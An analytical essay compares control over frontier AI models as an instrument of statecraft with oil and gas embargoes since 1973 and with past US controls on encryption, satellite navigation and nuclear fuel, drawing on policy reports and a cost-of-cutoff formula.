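# Access to Frontier AI as a Tool of Statecraft, Compared with Energy and Semiconductors

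## When control of a resource becomes power over other states

Economic statecraft is the use of trade, finance or technology by one government to influence others. Its oldest method is withholding goods. Governments have embargoed oil and gas for decades, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China. In 2026 governments began to take similar steps with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Washington briefly barred foreigners from two models made by the American company Anthropic, and Beijing drafted export controls on Chinese models. It is disputed whether control of these models gives a state the kind of power that control of oil and chips has given.

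In *Sovereignty by Download*, an essay for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Rohozinski calls access to frontier models a lever of statecraft and considers a country's control over its AI as important as control over energy was in the twentieth century. He thinks AI is the sharper tool in one respect, because a supplier can change the terms of access remotely through software. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a 2026 report for the Hudson Institute in Washington, Fried finds that governments already treat frontier models as strategic assets and no longer as digital services open to the world. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares American control over frontier models to China's control over magnets and Iran's control over the Strait of Hormuz.

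Segal is less sure, arguing in *The AI Balance of Power*, also for the Council, that AI's influence on geopolitics depends on how the technology develops. If advanced models speed up the building of their successors, the countries behind may never catch up. If progress meets bottlenecks, the middle powers may be right to hope that spreading AI through an economy matters as much as inventing it. Khasru (2026), in *Why the AI future won't be decided by algorithms and chatbots*, expects infrastructure to play the part that energy markets once played. Rohozinski himself reports that in April 2026 the leading open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download and run, was Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. This weakens the comparison to oil, because a state cannot embargo models that a rival gives away. The power gained by withholding models therefore depends largely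 on how much better they are than the free ones, and for how long.

### How a frontier model is made and delivered

Building a frontier model requires specialised chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Export controls are laws that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreigners. At this stage, American, Taiwanese or Dutch officials can enforce them by stopping physical goods at a border. The United States also applies its rules to some chips that foreign companies make with American technology.

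The chips go into data centres, tens of thousands at a time. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance (roughly, the combined power of linked AI chips) in May 2025, and China had about 15 per cent. Two governments may have a claim on any one data centre: that of the country where it stands and that of the country where its owner is headquartered. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and shows how much a country's position can differ depending on whether headquarters or territory is counted. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam's own firms hold one position, while its territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov caution that neither headquarters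 nor territory is enough by itself to establish government control.

The developer trains the model in the data centre, where chips process text, code and images for weeks or months. The chips adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions improve. The weights fit on ordinary storage drives, and anyone who holds them can run the model, given enough compute (processing power). A developer that publishes its weights cannot take them back, and American export rules exempt software that has already spread widely, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

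Most frontier developers keep their model weights private and sell access through an API. The user sends a prompt over the internet, and the provider's computers run the model and send back only the answer. Because the provider can refuse any new prompt, its home government can cut off users in any country by giving one company an order. In this respect, API access is more like pipeline gas than like chips, since a chip keeps working after delivery, while a user who loses API access keeps only past answers.

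It is unsettled whether American export law covers that exchange. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and the Harvard essay argues that a user who never sees the weights has not received the technology. The same objection applies to "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States that the law treats as exports to that person's country. The rules also have no standing category for weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have created one, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

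The government would probably reply by citing distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A foreign laboratory that queries a model enough can acquire some of its abilities without access to its weights. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority plausible, while Harvard Law Review called it novel and uncertain. Either way, Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) observes that Washington had moved beyond chips and weights to named commercial models that customers were already using.

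### From dependence to influence

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, define power as the ability to make a foreign government or firm do something it would otherwise not want to do. The target gives in only if doing so harms it less than the punishment for refusing would, or if the reward is worth more than what it gives up. The three economists trace the modern study of such power to Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, which he wrote in 1941 and 1942 with Germany's economic pressure on its neighbours in mind, and published in 1945.

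Hirschman distinguished between the supply effect and the influence effect of trade. The supply effect is that imports fill a state's stockpiles and strengthen its economy, especially when they come from reliable partners. According to an article on interest.co.nz, the same logic is at work today in the stockpiling of rare earths and the drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. The influence effect comes from a government's ability to stop trading. If stopping would hurt its partner far more than itself, the partner has a lasting reason to keep that government satisfied, and may adjust its own policies without being threatened. The harm depends on how much the partner gained from the trade and how long and difficult it would be to find a replacement. A small country may send half its exports to a large neighbour and still account for only 2 per cent of the neighbour's imports.

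Hirschman did not share Adam Smith's expectation that free trade would end this kind of dependence by spreading commerce over many small channels. To measure the danger, he devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade was. Liu and Yang (2025) make the idea more precise in *International Power*. In their model, a coercer's leverage rises with its share of the target's imports and falls the more easily the target can replace them. Because the target can also threaten to retaliate, the coercer's net leverage reflects the difference between the two countries' dependence on each other.

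Hirschman looked mainly at pairs of countries, while *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at whole networks. Payment systems and platforms become more useful as more people use them, so new members tend to join where many others already are, and in time most traffic runs through a few hubs. The paper's main example is SWIFT, the service through which banks send each other payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in 1973 to replace slow and insecure telex messages, and unintentionally gave governments a way to put pressure on other states. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

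A state with authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let the state give orders to its operator. The United States and its European allies could use SWIFT in both ways as long as they agreed. The United States could also make internet companies hand over information, but Farrell and Newman found no domestic institutions that would have let it order them to shut out other countries.

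Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had argued that interdependence makes both sides vulnerable and that new hubs would appear over time. Farrell and Newman answer that established networks resist change in the short to medium term. Their theory does not cover commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure, which describes oil shipped by tanker fairly well. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines what a state gains as a bargaining advantage, which may not lead to a concession.

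Frontier AI partly fits this account. A few American providers process prompts from all over the world, and the US CLOUD Act, as Rohozinski points out, gives Washington legal reach into data that American firms hold, wherever they store it. A panopticon effect is therefore emerging. Export-control law may now give the United States the power of exclusion it lacked over the internet, if the courts accept its use. But the lock-in is weaker. A bank gains little by leaving SWIFT unless other banks leave too, whereas a company can change its AI supplier alone, because the new model works just as well if the company's customers use a different one. Concentration in AI comes mostly from the expense and difficulty of building the best models, so the chokepoint lasts only while rivals' models are clearly worse.

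### What a cut-off costs the user

The strength of a chokepoint lends itself to a simple calculation. Suppose a user buys an input from several suppliers and spends a share *s* of the total on one of them, who then withdraws. How much more must the user pay for the same result? That depends on *s* and on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily the user replaces one supplier's product with another's when their relative prices change. For σ above 1, the standard economic model of such choices gives a cost increase by the factor

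(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

In that model, the cost of a unit of the combined input, raised to the power 1 − σ, is a sum with one term for each supplier. Each term's fraction of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending, so removing a supplier with share *s* leaves 1 − *s* of the sum. The unit cost is therefore multiplied by (1 − *s*)^(1/(1 − σ)).

With *s* = 0.8, one fifth of the sum is left. If σ = 2, the exponent is −1 and the cost rises to 5 times its original level. If σ = 5, the exponent is −1/4 and the cost rises to the fourth root of 5, or about 1.5, times its original level. The same loss of supply is therefore ruinous for a user with σ = 2 but only an expensive nuisance for a user with σ = 5.

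| Share of spending lost (s) | Cost factor if σ = 2 | Cost factor if σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.19 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.78 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.11 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.16 |

The factor grows without limit as *s* approaches 1. At σ = 2, raising *s* from 50 to 80 per cent adds 3 to the factor, and raising *s* from 90 to 99 per cent adds 90.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) use the same expression in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, but their share covers only what a country spends on foreign suppliers. Home producers can further reduce the harm from a cutoff. Suppose the country buys 40 per cent of the input abroad and loses 80 per cent of that foreign supply. If the elasticity between home and foreign goods is half the elasticity among foreign ones, as the economists assume, the cost of the whole input rises by about 14 per cent when σ = 5, compared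 with 50 per cent under the simple formula. When σ = 2, it rises by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 5.

Clayton and colleagues set σ at 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services. Using 2019 data, they estimate that China's power over other countries comes almost entirely from manufacturing, while finance is an important source of America's. The United States and its allies often supply more than 80 or 90 per cent of the financial services a country imports. At σ = 1.78, a fall in that share from 90 to 80 per cent cuts the cost factor from about 19 to about 8. They therefore argue that a rival supplier with only a tenth of the market can free a small or medium-sized country from much of the pressure, without gaining much power over the country itself.

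They give no σ for AI models, and it probably varies widely by task. A firm that uses a model to summarise documents could change supplier in an afternoon, but one that hunts for obscure software flaws might need the best model available.

The potential loss also limits what the coercer can ask, since a target would do better to refuse a demand larger than that loss. But the calculation describes the medium run, after users have rearranged their purchases, so it leaves out the first weeks of disruption, which may be the worst. It also holds the remaining suppliers' prices constant, which is doubtful for AI because the second-best provider could run short of compute if many customers moved to it at once. Clayton and colleagues leave three things to later work: indirect supply through value chains, changing elasticities, and the time it takes to build new capacity. The formula expresses losses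 in money, which is a poor measure of military losses, and it counts only the user's losses, not the supplier's lost sales.

### Six questions for every case

Theory and arithmetic together suggest six questions to put to any resource, whether crude oil, a chip or a model.

1. How concentrated is supply? This is the *s* of the formula, but the suppliers to count are governments. Three American AI companies under one export law are, for this purpose, a single supplier. Producers in several allied countries become one only if their governments act together.

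2. Can the state exclude one user while others are served? Traders can resell a commodity, which makes it hard to aim an embargo. API providers know their accounts but not always their users' nationality. By Fried's account, Anthropic had no technical means of filtering its customers by nationality in real time, so the June order cost Americans the two models as well.

3. How good is the substitute, and how quickly can the user get it? Clayton and colleagues give the example of ASML's lithography machines: withholding them from China has force only to the extent that China cannot buy or build something close. A substitute that will be excellent in ten years gives little protection now.

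4. How soon does harm begin? Stockpiles delay it, and so do durable goods. API access has no stockpile, so the loss of the service is immediate, but the harm depends on how much work has come to rely on it.

5. What does denial cost the state that imposes it? Beyond lost sales and retaliation there is a slower cost, as customers begin to prepare for the next cut-off. Segal warns that if Washington oversteps with its own AI firms, foreign partners may come to distrust American technology and adopt less of it. In the 2026 model of Clayton and colleagues a dominant state can even gain power by committing itself to limits on coercion, because other countries then have less reason to leave its network.

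6. Is a demand attached? Without one, there may be harm to the target but there is no bargain for it to accept.

### Denial for security and denial for concessions

The last question separates protective denial from coercive denial, which can look identical from outside. Protective denial keeps a capability from certain actors. It works as long as the target lacks the capability, whatever the target thinks or does, and fails if the target finds a good substitute. Coercive denial aims to change the target's conduct. During the Suez crisis of 1956, an example that Clayton and colleagues use, the United States threatened to withhold support for Britain's currency reserves while the pound was under attack, and Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal. Such a threat works best if nobody has to carry it out, and the target must believe that complying will bring relief. Inducement, the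 offer of access in return for something, also depends on the target deciding that it will gain by complying. It gives the target less reason than a threat does to build its own supply in advance, because refusing an offer leaves the target no worse off than before.

Protective and coercive denial also have different standards of success. David Baldwin, whose *Economic Statecraft* (1985) is a founding work of the field, held that full compliance almost never happens. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) summarises him as arguing that an economic instrument should be compared with the alternatives and with what would have happened without it. Protective denial is then measured against the capability the target would otherwise have had, and coercive denial against the policy the target would otherwise have followed.

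A restriction imposed for security reasons can also give a government influence over other states. The United States justified its 2026 restrictions on AI models on grounds of national security and nonproliferation. Fried reports that the French government's advisory council on AI called them "the materialization of the kill switch". The United States demanded nothing of France in the order, so by the test above it was not coercing France. But the order showed the French that the United States might back a future request with a threat to cut off access. A government that changes its policy because of that possibility is already subject to what Hirschman called the influence effect.

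## Oil and gas embargoes since 1973

The Arab oil embargo of 1973 and 1974 is the usual benchmark for withholding a resource to apply political pressure. The oil price quadrupled while it lasted, and many observers concluded that the producers now had power over Europe and Japan. Russia's reduction of gas supplies to Europe from 2021 is the nearest modern equivalent. Both did great economic damage, but neither won the main concession the supplier wanted.

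### The Arab oil embargo

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Ten days later the Persian Gulf states, which had been arguing with the oil companies over prices, raised the posted price of their oil by 70 per cent. On 17 October the members of the Organization of Arab Petroleum Exporting Countries (OAPEC), except Iraq, agreed to cut production. Over the next few days they also stopped shipments to the United States, which was rearming Israel, and to the Netherlands. OPEC, a wider group that also included Iran, Nigeria and Venezuela, took no part in the embargo, and its non-Arab members kept selling to everyone.

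The Arab governments planned to deepen the cuts by 5 per cent a month until Israel left the territories it had occupied in 1967 and the Palestinians regained their "legitimate rights". *The Power of Oil* (Licklider 1988) describes how the governments sorted their customers by attitude to the conflict. Britain counted as friendly and could in theory have all the Arab oil it wanted. Canada needed at least a month to find out whether it was on the embargo list. Accounts of the targets differ, and Origins' *The Yom Kippur War and the OPEC Oil Embargo* lists both Japan and Britain among them.

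Arab output in November 1973 was about 4.4 million barrels a day below its September level, and extra production elsewhere made up part of the loss. Oil & Gas Journal's *The oil weapon* estimates that world supply fell by only 5 per cent and that the fall effectively lasted two months, although the embargo officially ended in March 1974. The price of oil meanwhile rose from around $3 to nearly $12 a barrel, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections.

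A 5 per cent shortfall could hardly have quadrupled the price of oil by itself. That would require a price elasticity of demand of about −0.04, meaning that a 10 per cent rise in price would reduce consumption by less than half a per cent. The price also stayed high after the embargo ended. The journal lists other causes, including hoarding, a lack of spare production capacity, and American price controls that discouraged domestic drilling and encouraged imports.

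The embargoing states won mostly rhetorical concessions. On 6 November the Netherlands signed a European Community statement calling on Israel to end its "territorial occupation", but the Dutch foreign minister had recommended almost the same policy in 1972. The Arab governments kept the embargo on the Dutch anyway. They apparently asked Japan to break off diplomatic and economic relations with Israel, give the Arabs military aid and put pressure on Washington. Japan vaguely threatened to "reconsider" its policy towards Israel and promised up to $3.3 billion in aid to the region, much of which it seems never to have paid. It met none of the four demands, yet the producers declared it friendly on 25 December. Licklider identifies only one change that may have been more than rhetoric, the refusal of European governments to let the United States use their bases to resupply Israel.

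In January 1974 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, negotiated an Israeli withdrawal from part of the Sinai. The producers lifted the embargo in March, while he was working on a second agreement, between Israel and Syria. Licklider disagrees with writers who count this diplomacy as a success for the embargo, because Washington had favoured a negotiated exchange of land for peace long before 1973 and Kissinger was more worried about a confrontation with the Soviet Union. In any case, Israel still held most of the occupied territory when the embargo ended.

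The producers' main gain was money. Licklider attributes much of the later shift towards the Arab position to the producers' new wealth, which made them customers that no exporting country wanted to offend. But OPEC's oil revenue fell from $440 billion in 1974 to $340 billion in 1978, in constant dollars, and by the mid-1980s its members had lost most of their market share as buyers saved fuel and found oil elsewhere.

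### Why the embargo leaked and the production cut did not

Suppose the world uses 100 barrels of oil a day, and the embargoing producers supply 30 of them. The target country uses 20 barrels, 10 of them from those producers. If the producers refuse to sell to the target but pump as much as before, they must sell those 10 barrels to someone else. Their new customers then need 10 fewer barrels from other suppliers, and the target can buy those. The target does not run short, though it pays for longer voyages and perhaps for oil that suits its refineries less well.

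If the producers instead pump 5 barrels fewer, rerouting tankers cannot replace them. Buyers bid up the price until some of them use less, and all of them pay it, including countries friendly to the producers. A production cut therefore hurts far more than an embargo, but the producers cannot choose which countries it hurts.

During the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Britain refused to send the Netherlands any oil and opposed the oil companies' efforts to spread the shortage evenly. The companies did so anyway by shipping non-Arab oil to the embargoed countries, and the Dutch lost no more of their supply than their neighbours did. The Netherlands also exported natural gas to other European countries, and its warning that it might stop helped persuade them to cooperate.

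Two earlier embargoes without production cuts had done little. In 1956 Saudi Arabia stopped selling oil to Britain and France over their attack on Egypt. The closure of the Suez Canal and the sabotage of a pipeline took a further 2 million barrels a day off the market, but this was less than the world's spare capacity, and the price rose by only 25 cents a barrel. In 1967 several Arab states embargoed the United States, Britain and West Germany for almost three months, but all three continued to receive Arab oil. The comparison supports the view that the production cut did the damage in 1973, and Resources, the magazine of an American environmental economics institute, calls the 1973 embargo itself "largely symbolic". However, the comparison is imperfect because little spare capacity was left by 1973.

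### Russian gas and Europe

Gas is easier to withhold from a single customer when it comes by pipeline. The supplier controls the flow at its own end, and the pipeline leads to fixed places, whereas a tanker can change course. A customer that loses its supply needs another pipeline with spare capacity or a terminal that can receive liquefied natural gas (LNG), which travels by ship. Gas is also bulky and expensive to store. When Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, cut off Bulgaria in April 2022, it kept sending gas across Bulgaria to Serbia and Hungary.

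In 2021 Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the gas the European Union imported. That year Gazprom met its long-term contracts but sold little beyond them, and left its storage sites in Europe unusually empty before the winter. In October President Vladimir Putin said more gas could flow as soon as Germany approved a new pipeline, Nord Stream 2. Germany halted the approval in February 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

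In March 2022 Russia demanded that gas buyers in "unfriendly" countries pay through an arrangement that converted their money into roubles. Some large companies, including Italy's Eni, opened the necessary accounts. The main buyers in Poland, Bulgaria, Finland, the Netherlands and Denmark refused, and Gazprom stopped supplying them. It then reduced deliveries to Germany through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline to 40 per cent of capacity in June, 20 per cent in July and nothing by early September. The company blamed turbine repairs, but the Kremlin's spokesman said that full supplies would return only when the West lifted its sanctions. Explosions wrecked the pipeline later in September.

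The European benchmark gas price rose from below €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to about €340 in August 2022. A cut in total supply was again the cause. After Russia cut Poland off, Poland could buy gas from Germany, but the two countries were then competing with each other and with Asian buyers for the same LNG. The cost formula in the previous section would put the lasting cost of losing 45 per cent of supply at about 13 per cent, using the elasticity of 6 that Clayton and colleagues adopt for goods. The actual price rise was far larger, mainly because of the early disruption and other suppliers' price rises, which the formula leaves out. EU governments set aside more than €500 billion to protect households and businesses from high energy prices, and Germany had to nationalise Uniper, its largest importer of Russian gas.

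At first Russia profited, since the price rose faster than its sales fell, and Gazprom reported record earnings for the first half of 2022. But Russia depended on the pipelines as much as Europe did. Gazprom's west Siberian fields had no pipeline to China, which Russia supplies from fields further east, so the company could not redirect most of the gas it no longer sold to Europe. Russian deliveries to the EU fell from about 150 billion cubic metres in 2021 to little more than 40 billion in 2023, and Gazprom made its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

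Russia's share of EU gas imports was down to about 13 per cent in 2025. The change in volumes in 2026 is less clear. Euronews' *Russian gas imports rise despite EU phase-out* (2026) reported an increase, but two weeks later *Евросоюз снизил закупки российского газа* (2026), from the Russian outlet Lenta.ru, used Eurostat data to report a 10 per cent fall. The two may have measured different things, as spending can fall while volumes rise. The EU spent €3.4 billion on Russian pipeline gas in the first seven months of the year, according to Lenta.ru's *Масштабы падения поставок российского газа в Евросоюз подсчитали* (2026). The bill for LNG from the Russian Arctic was larger, at €7.9 billion, according to Euronews' *EU paid €7.9bn for Russian Arctic LNG amid record imports* (2026). Europe has thus replaced most of its Russian pipeline gas but still buys a good deal of Russian LNG. EU law will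 ban the remaining LNG from the start of 2027 and the pipeline gas from that autumn.

### How often energy pressure wins concessions

Licklider's study is the most careful test of the 1973 case. He examined the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands, five targets that differed widely in their dependence on Middle Eastern oil and in how the Arab states treated them. He traced each country's policy towards the Arab-Israeli conflict from 1967 to 1982 and compared the embargo with other possible causes of any change. His sources were published material in English and interviews with officials, journalists and academics. He found that the embargo's short-term effect on policy was "small or negligible". All five governments later became more sympathetic to the Palestinians, at least in what they said, but hardly any of the Dutch, Canadians or Americans he interviewed mentioned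 fear of another cut-off as an important reason.

Officials have a motive to deny that they gave in to pressure, so the interviews call for some caution. The voting and diplomatic records are harder to dismiss. Licklider ranks what one state may do to another in five steps, from mildest to most severe: verbal disagreement, better relations with its enemy, symbolic gestures, economic coercion and military force. The Arab demands amounted to making Israel give up territory and belonged to the top two steps, but the responses stayed near the bottom of the scale.

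Other scholars judged the result differently. Klaus Knorr counted the events of 1973 among four examples of successful economic coercion, although he doubted that the embargo itself had contributed much. Licklider accepts that some of the 103 uses of economic sanctions that scholars had listed for the years 1914 to 1984 succeeded. But he concludes, in line with most of the research he reviews, that sanctions alone can rarely make a government change a policy it considers important.

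One explanation draws on Hakan Wiberg's three conditions for a successful embargo. The embargo must keep the product from the target, the loss must damage the target's economy, and the damage must change its leaders' minds. In 1973 the third condition was the hardest to meet. No party in the Dutch parliament argued that the government had brought the embargo on itself by supporting Israel, and no prominent politician in any of the five countries seems to have changed position. Oil & Gas Journal adds that American sympathy for Israel rose during the embargo and fell afterwards. It argues that Arab governments impose embargoes largely to calm anger at home, in which case foreign concessions are a poor measure of an embargo's success.

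The gas cases are few, and commercial disputes over prices and debts complicate most of them. Russia cut supplies to Ukraine in January 2006 and again in January 2009, when much of south-eastern Europe lost its gas for about two weeks. Russia made its clearest political gain in 2010 by offering a discount. Ukraine extended the lease on Russia's naval base at Sevastopol by 25 years in return for gas that was roughly 30 per cent cheaper, though the two earlier cut-offs may have influenced its decision. In 2022 Russia won only the new payment arrangement, and only from some buyers. None of the five countries named above gave up sanctions or stopped helping Ukraine, and Finland had applied to join NATO three days before it lost its gas. The five governments faced the same war, so they are hardly independent cases, but the pattern resembles 1973 in that small demands about payment or wording sometimes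 succeeded and demands about war and security failed.

Denying energy to an enemy in wartime has a better reputation for success. Bordoff and Meghan O'Sullivan recall that the British admiral Reginald Bacon attributed most of Germany's collapse in the First World War to the oil blockade. Bacon may have overrated the blockade because he was a naval officer, but it only had to weaken Germany, not persuade it to change its policies.

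### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

A state that controls a shipping route can target an oil embargo in a way that a seller of oil cannot. After the United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran attacked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and then began to choose which ships could pass. Fortune (2026) reported that India, Pakistan, Iraq, Malaysia and China discussed passage directly with Tehran. *Chokepoints and coercion* (Heerman and Wessel, 2026) describes how shipowners had to declare their cargo, destination, ownership and crew nationalities, and how Iran announced tolls of up to $2 million a passage.

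However, Iran could not confine the harm to its enemies. Flows through the Strait of Hormuz fell from about 20 million barrels a day to an average of 2.7 million between March and May, and a benchmark price for North Sea crude reached a record $144 in April, more than double its pre-war level. These figures come from *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries founded in 1974 in response to the Arab embargo. Even China, whose ships Iran favoured, cut its crude imports by 40 per cent between February and May, drawing partly on stored oil.

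Iran's closure of the strait also weakens part of an earlier argument. Hughes and Long's *Is There an Oil Weapon?* argued that the United States dominated the oil market more than any producer did, and that its military superiority gave it the power to cut off supplies. The United States blockaded Iran's ports, but for months it could not restore normal traffic through the narrow strait on Iran's coast.

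Iran gained little that lasted. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran promised 60 days of safe, toll-free passage in the June agreement that briefly ended the war. In turn, the United States lifted its blockade, but reimposed it after the truce collapsed in July. By mid-October the Middle East was exporting slightly more oil than before the war, counting routes that avoid the strait, although attacks on ships continued. On 19 November Brent crude, the main international benchmark, was about $93 a barrel, roughly $30 more than a year earlier, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Continues Downward Plummet As Iran War Reshapes World Energy Market* (2026).

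### Stocks and new suppliers

The IEA requires members that are net oil importers to hold reserves equal to at least 90 days of net imports. American responses to the embargo also included the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a national 55 mph speed limit and fuel economy standards for cars, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The United States and the Oil Embargo*.

When the war began in 2026, governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held 1.25 billion barrels for emergencies, and companies held another 600 million under government orders, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026). On 11 March the IEA's members agreed to release 400 million barrels, their largest release ever. That would replace only about 23 days of the flow missing from the strait, but there were other sources of relief. The world had entered the crisis with a surplus of oil, Saudi Arabia sent more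 than 5 million barrels a day out through its Red Sea port, and American exports reached a record. Gulf producers lost about 1.3 billion barrels in under four months, roughly a tenth of world supply, and the price a little more than doubled. In 1973 the price quadrupled with a loss half that size. The two markets differ in many ways, but stocks and spare pipelines probably explain part of the difference in price.

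Europe had to build much of its protection during the gas crisis. EU gas consumption fell by about 13 per cent in 2022, partly because factories closed or cut production. New rules set minimum levels for gas in storage before each winter. Germany, which had no LNG terminal, opened its first in December 2022, ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Norway became the EU's largest gas supplier. But the EU also came to depend on the United States, which supplied more than half of its LNG by 2025.

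The six questions from the previous section have different answers for the two fuels:

| Question | Arab oil, 1973–74 | Russian gas, from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| How concentrated was supply? | Moderately: Arab producers acted together, but others kept selling | Highly: one country supplied about 45% of EU imports, mostly through one state company |
| Could the supplier exclude one user? | Barely, because companies redirected cargoes | Yes, until neighbours could pass gas on |
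| How good and how quick was the substitute? | Other producers' oil within weeks; fuel savings and new oilfields over about a decade | LNG and Norwegian gas within one or two years, at a much higher price |
| How soon did harm begin? | Within weeks, through the world price | Within months, depending on storage and the season |
| What did denial cost the supplier? | Nothing at first, then most of its market share by the mid-1980s | Little in 2022, then most of its largest export market |
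| Was a demand attached? | Yes, a public and very large one | Yes, but it changed over time, and Gazprom also gave technical reasons |

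## Encryption, satellite navigation and nuclear fuel: three technologies governments rationed

An embargo on oil or gas reduces how much a country can buy. Governments have also rationed technologies by limiting their quality or attaching conditions to their supply. The United States let foreigners have only weaker versions of encryption and satellite navigation, and it attached conditions to nuclear fuel, which buyers need for decades. Writers on AI often compare these cases with controls on frontier models. Satellite navigation is the closest match, because the American government could change the quality of the service remotely after people had come to rely on it.

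### 40-bit encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War the United States classed it as a munition, and well into the 1990s companies needed a government licence to sell most encryption products abroad, though Americans could use encryption of any strength at home. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the licences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the State Department generally allowed commercial exports with 40-bit keys.

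A key is a string of ones and zeros, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, 40-bit keys. An attacker can try them one after another, and on average will find the right one halfway through. Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, announced that he had used this method to decrypt a message that a security company had published as a challenge. Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 idle university computers, which together tried 100 billion keys an hour. Trying every key would have taken 11 hours, but he found the right one in three and a half.

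A year earlier, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, had worked out how long a search would take with the technology of late 1995. Their figures give these average times:

| Attacker's equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| One programmable chip on a $400 card | 5 hours | About 38 years |
| $10,000 of programmable chips | 12 minutes | About 18 months |
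| $300,000 of programmable chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $10 million of custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

Trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work as trying every 40-bit key. Even so, in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit message in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tried 92 billion keys a second, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds. Trying every 128-bit key would have taken it more than 10^20 years.

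Strong encryption costs hardly more to run than weak encryption, and the mathematics was public, so foreign companies could sell what American companies could not. American companies complained that making one product for home and another for abroad was impractical, and Goldberg pointed out that Americans often ended up with the weak version too.

In late 1996 the Clinton administration let software companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop, within two years, a "key recovery" system, in which a third party holds a spare key that the police can obtain. In 1998 it dropped the condition for these products. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of products with keys of any length to non-government users, although the products still needed a technical review and seven countries on the American terrorism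 list remained excluded. That October the United States chose Rijndael, a cipher designed by two Belgians, as its new encryption standard.

The controls probably made foreign messages easier to read for some years, since most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. But the controls could not keep strong encryption from anyone who made an effort to get it, which is a serious weakness in a policy aimed at hostile governments and criminals.

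### Code as speech

The Commerce Department treated posting an encryption program on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written a program called Snuffle, sued, arguing that source code, the text a programmer writes, is speech and that the government may not require a licence for speech. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, with no firm deadlines and no review by a court. The dissenting judge thought encryption source code was closer to a device than to speech, because most people use it to protect their messages, not to express anything.

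In September the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. After the rules changed in 2000, the Commerce Department told Bernstein he could post his code.

Other judges had been less sympathetic. The State Department let Philip Karn export a book of encryption code but not a diskette containing the same code, and a federal court in Washington declined to interfere in what it considered a foreign policy dispute. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, lost in a federal court there, but an appeals court revived his case in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, though it accepted that national security might still justify the controls. The government had relaxed the controls before any court issued a final ruling against them.

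A developer who wanted to publish a model's weights could cite these rulings, though nobody can read billions of weights the way programmers read source code. The rulings are less helpful to a company that sells API access, since it has no code it wants to publish.

### The weak modes that remained in 2015

A browser and a secure website begin each connection by agreeing on an encryption method. In the 1990s, the designers of the web's security protocol included weak "export" methods to satisfy the American rules. Many websites still accepted these methods fifteen years after the rules changed. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* reports that 8.4 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular web domains accepted them in a March 2015 scan.

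The researchers also found a way to exploit this, which they called Logjam. The attacker sits between the browser and the website and alters the browser's opening message to request export encryption. The website replies with a 512-bit prime number, from which the two sides derive a key. It signs the number but not the name of the method, so the attacker can relabel the reply as ordinary encryption and the browser will accept it. Primes of that size are weak because known methods of recovering the key are much faster than trying every possibility. After a week of computing on one prime, the researchers could break a connection that used it in about 70 seconds, and 92 per cent of the vulnerable popular sites used one of just two primes. FREAK, another attack from 2015, exploited export methods based on a different kind of public-key encryption.

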